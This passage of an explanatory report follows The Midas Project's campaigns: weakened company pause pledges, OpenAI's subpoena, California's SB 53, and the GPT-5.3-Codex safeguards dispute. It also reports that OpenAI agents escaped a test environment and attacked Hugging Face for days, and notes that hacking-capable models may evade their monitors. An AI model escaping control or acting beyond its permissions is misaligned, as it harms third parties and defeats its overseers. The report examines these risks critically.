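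The reviewers made similar criticisms of the other leading companies. They said that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and that Meta had weakened its commitments. In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR still found that all four companies had conditions for halting development. Both findings can be true because a company can keep a rule about stopping while adding exceptions to it.

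The main reason companies give is competition, which was also Google's reason for making its February 2025 policy depend on what other companies did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could disadvantage companies whose competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had already accepted part of this argument in the previous version of its policy, where it wrote that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small and it might lower its requirements.

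If one company releases a model that gives a would-be bomb-maker some useful help, a second can release an equally helpful model and correctly say that it has added little to the danger. A third can release a slightly more helpful model and compare it with the first two. Each step looks small, but after enough of them every company is selling models that none would have considered acceptable at the start. Meta's threshold has this weakness because it applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge the companies' problem but also warn that the companies could collectively lower their standards in this way. A fixed upper limit that applied whatever competitors did would prevent this, though a company that kept to it might have to stop while its competitors continued.

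By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. The companies had already made one joint promise to stop, in Seoul, which a Chinese developer also signed. That promise lacked verification, so the companies' new condition is sensible, but it does not replace the promise.

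It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. They allow companies to change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that xAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification, which is hard to defend under even the most generous reading of the commitments. Google DeepMind, for example, had tied one threshold to AI that roughly doubled the speed of AI progress compared with 2020–2024, and the next version of its framework left out both the figure and the dates.

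An explanation may not be enough for a change as large as Anthropic's. It is hard to see why governments would have announced the promise to stop, which the UK government highlighted in its press release, if companies could set it aside by explaining why. This favours the narrower reading of the text, under which companies may change how they test and protect their models but must still stop if the protections fail.

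Removing the pledge from a company policy is not quite the same as breaking it. Anthropic would break its promise if it continued with a model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold. But signatories also agreed to set out what they would do when a model reached that point, and the public learns very little from a plan to consider pausing. On balance, Anthropic followed the procedure for changing its approach, but that procedure was probably never meant to cover dropping the pledge.

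The tracker's best grade is also out of date. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy was at version 2.0 when The Midas Project gave it a B-. Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since, and the latest version is 3.4.

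## The group's campaigns on OpenAI and industry lobbying, 2025–2026

After the tracker, The Midas Project began to investigate individual targets in more depth, mainly OpenAI. It first examined how OpenAI was run, and in February 2026 it alleged that the company had broken California law. Later that year it looked into the AI industry's political spending. Johnston spoke for the group throughout, and no public source links Pham to any of this work.

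### The OpenAI Files and the restructuring letter

The OpenAI Files collect concerns about OpenAI's governance, its leaders' integrity and its internal culture. On its home page, The Midas Project calls them the most comprehensive such collection to date. They draw on existing reports and insiders' accounts, which the group argues together show OpenAI drifting from its original mission.

Readers can easily miss a pattern in stories about a company that come out over several years in different places. Collecting the stories makes a pattern easier to see, but it doesn't make any of them better supported. If five articles rely on the same two former employees, the case is only as strong as those two people's testimony. The group also set out to document concerns, so the Files are closer to a case against the company than to a balanced history.

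OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. In an open letter, The Midas Project and its partners asked OpenAI seven questions about the plan. More than 10,000 people signed the letter, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. Because the request was modest, people who disagreed about whether OpenAI should restructure at all could still sign.

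OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, as Landymore noted in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. There is no sign that the letter changed the terms. California's Attorney General, who helped oversee the restructuring, had legal powers over it that the letter's signatories lacked.

### OpenAI's subpoena

In autumn 2025 OpenAI served Johnston with a subpoena at his home as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and was suing it for abandoning its founding mission. The Midas Project was not a party to the case, but lawyers can use subpoenas to demand evidence from outsiders too. NBC News reported in October that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

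Johnston said OpenAI asked for the names of every former employee the group had spoken to and what the group had told them. He said it also asked about every congressional office and potential investor the group had contacted, and for every text message and document related in any way to the restructuring. Johnston called the experience "a bit scary". Landymore describes only a demand for documents, although the headline uses the word "threats".

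Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company on X, writing that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued OpenAI and that this raised "transparency questions". Johnston replied that the group had formed 19 months earlier and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He added that it would gladly have told OpenAI so if asked. He also pointed out that the group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

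OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who was paying its critics, because secret funding from Musk would have mattered to the lawsuit and to anyone reading their work. The group doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so outsiders must take Johnston's denial partly on trust.

But the rest of the record fits the denial well. Months before the subpoena, the group had named xAI in its tracker among the companies that fell short and had drawn attention to xAI's missed deadline. Musk would have had little reason to fund that. The founding date is very weak evidence of a link, because new AI groups were appearing frequently in early 2024.

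The demands also went much further than Kwon's question. Financial records would show whether Musk had paid the group. A list of former employees who had talked to Johnston would show very little about that, but it would tell OpenAI who was talking to a critic. A group that relies on insiders can't work for long if they expect the company to learn their names. Lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to frighten anyone, though they could still have had that effect.

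Landymore suggests a motive, noting that OpenAI was finishing its restructuring and opposing a California bill on children's use of AI. Both this suggestion and Kwon's suspicion about the group's founding are inferences from timing.

Weeks later Johnston reported that insurance brokers were refusing to cover the group because of news coverage of the subpoena. He wrote that making an organisation uninsurable was one way to constrain its speech, and that "maybe" this was what had happened. His word is the only evidence for the refusals, but they are plausible, since an insurer would worry about covering a small charity that a very large company had just subpoenaed. They would have happened whether or not OpenAI intended them. The group kept going, and its next allegation against OpenAI was more serious.

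### What SB 53 requires

The Seoul commitments had no penalties, so in 2025 the group could do little more than embarrass a company that broke them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of the same promises enforceable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that it requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework for "catastrophic risks". These are incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A large developer must also:

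- follow its published framework, and not mislead the public about whether it does;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risk from using its models internally;
- report an incident in which loss of control of a model causes harm, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

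The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, mentions only one private right to sue, for whistleblowers inside a company who suffer retaliation. The Midas Project could therefore publish an allegation and hope that the Attorney General took it up, but it had no obvious way to bring a case itself.

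Like the Seoul commitments, SB 53 lets companies write and revise their own frameworks. Johnston described the minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company could easily comply with a weak framework but might break the law by falling slightly short of a demanding one. The framework's exact wording matters much more than it did under the Seoul commitments, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was largely about wording.

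### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. In effect, OpenAI was saying that the model could code well enough to help cause significant harm, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

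The Midas Project alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had rated the model "high", but the group found no sign that it had put these safeguards in place before release.

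A rating about hacking can trigger safeguards against deception because a model that is very good at breaking into computers might also be good at getting around the systems that monitor it. Ordinary protections against misuse are aimed at customers, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or closing the account of someone who keeps making them. These protections don't help much if the model itself is pursuing something its operators don't want.

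OpenAI denied the violation and told Nolan it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It said the group had misread the framework, because the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model lacked that autonomy and so didn't need the safeguards.

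The two interpretations differ for a model that can break into a well-defended network with an expert's guidance but loses track of its plan after an hour alone. The group thinks the policy requires OpenAI to add the safeguards for such a model, while OpenAI thinks it doesn't, because the model could do little damage on its own initiative. OpenAI's interpretation describes a sensible policy, but it is much less clear that this was the policy OpenAI had published.

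OpenAI described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that they didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity instead of admitting it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

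This is the group's best argument. OpenAI published the clarification in the safety report for the model that the rule affected, when it already knew the model's rating and wanted to release it. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had always understood the rule that way. There would have been much less dispute if OpenAI had published the same sentence six months earlier.

OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it did, based on "proxy evaluations", which test something easier to measure that the company believes indicates autonomy, and on the judgement of experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was still working on better tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, and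 that the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The benchmark point is weaker than it sounds, because the best model in the world at working alone may still be bad at it. To show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, the group would need to say how many hours of independent work count as "long-range" and show that the model could manage them. But OpenAI has the same problem. If it can't say how much autonomy is too much or measure it directly, its finding that the model didn't have enough to matter is mostly a judgement by its own employees.

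It is hard to predict how a court would view this. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are also reluctant to penalize someone for breaking a rule that nobody could understand, which would help it. The Midas Project had criticized companies' vague thresholds in its tracker a year earlier, when vagueness mostly meant lower marks on a report card, but under SB 53 a vague rule might be a legal defence.

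The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. But by its own account, the company released its first model with a "high" cyber rating under a rule it considered ambiguous.

### What the Attorney General has done since

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but apparently not over this. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Soon afterwards, Bonta said he was "beefing up" his office's expertise on AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. State authorities had also told OpenAI of their "ongoing interest" in its safety efforts. Bonta's examples of unacceptable behaviour were chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide, neither of which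 involves a coding model's safeguards.

The lawsuit grew out of an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The next month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect those processes better. The head of an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might well be needed, but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply.

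Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and demanded more information the following month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and failing to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that the company obstructed Bonta's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are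 not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked extensively to understand what happened and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not directly under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but it may claim a great many violations. Bonta has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and there is no evidence that the group's allegation prompted the lawsuit.

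Bonta and the group both accuse OpenAI of practising less caution than it publicly describes. The Hugging Face attack makes the danger behind the disputed rule, a model that hacks well and acts without permission, look much less hypothetical. It doesn't show that the group was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, because different models carried out the attack.

### The super PAC investigations

The group's other main target in 2026 was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Supporters of the AI industry formed it in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the industry in the 2026 midterms. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on AI policy.

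The newsletter Obsolete described Johnston's findings in September 2026. In the first of these, from that spring, he reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that it didn't use the platform and had not known about it until it saw the article. It said a vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended its relationship with the vendor.

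In that reply, the organisation accepted that one of its vendors had probably used the platform, and disputed only who knew. Its leaders may not have known, because political groups hire contractors who hire other contractors, and nobody at the top may ask how the work gets done. Still, an organisation that pays people to influence the public is responsible for finding out how they do it.

About a week after that report, the journalist Taylor Lorenz published an article in WIRED on Build American AI's use of influencers. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, and Lorenz had received an offer herself. The reporting was hers rather than the group's, though the two later worked together.

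Johnston also documented pornographic bot accounts boosting social media posts affiliated with organisations that Leading the Future backed. The shares are public, but they don't show who set up the accounts or paid for the boost. It could have been the super PAC, a vendor trying to make its results look better, or a bot operator sharing popular political posts to make its accounts seem human.

Lorenz and Johnston then claimed that Build American AI was connected to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, it posted an image of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". Lorenz and Johnston noted that figures associated with the super PAC had blamed this sort of language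 for the attacks on Altman.

If Build American AI did control both accounts, it was manufacturing the extremism that its allies then held against their opponents. The posts are public, but who ran the accounts, and on whose instructions, is an inference from the connection Lorenz and Johnston drew. A link to a contractor would support a much weaker conclusion than a link to the organisation's managers. Nothing suggests that the posts inspired the attack on Altman.

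People in Washington often treat Leading the Future as speaking for OpenAI, and *Obsolete* argues that they have good reason to. Brockman gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, helped set it up. Build American AI's executive director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI denies funding or supporting either organisation. It says Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future or see into its operations. Lehane says he is not involved in its day-to-day work.

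The donation and Lehane's early role are well documented, but any claim that OpenAI as a company paid for or approved the tactics Johnston uncovered is not well documented. The text message conflicts with the company's explicit denial. The argument that Brockman and Lehane could have stopped the tactics comes from *Obsolete*, not from The Midas Project.

Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relayed a New York Times report that he would not give the second half. Yildirim attributes this to an intense public backlash and does not mention The Midas Project. In June Brockman had already told colleagues that he felt terrible about how the super PAC reflected on OpenAI and had no plans to donate more. Johnston's first findings came out before that message, as did a lot of other criticism,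 and no source credits the group with changing Brockman's mind.
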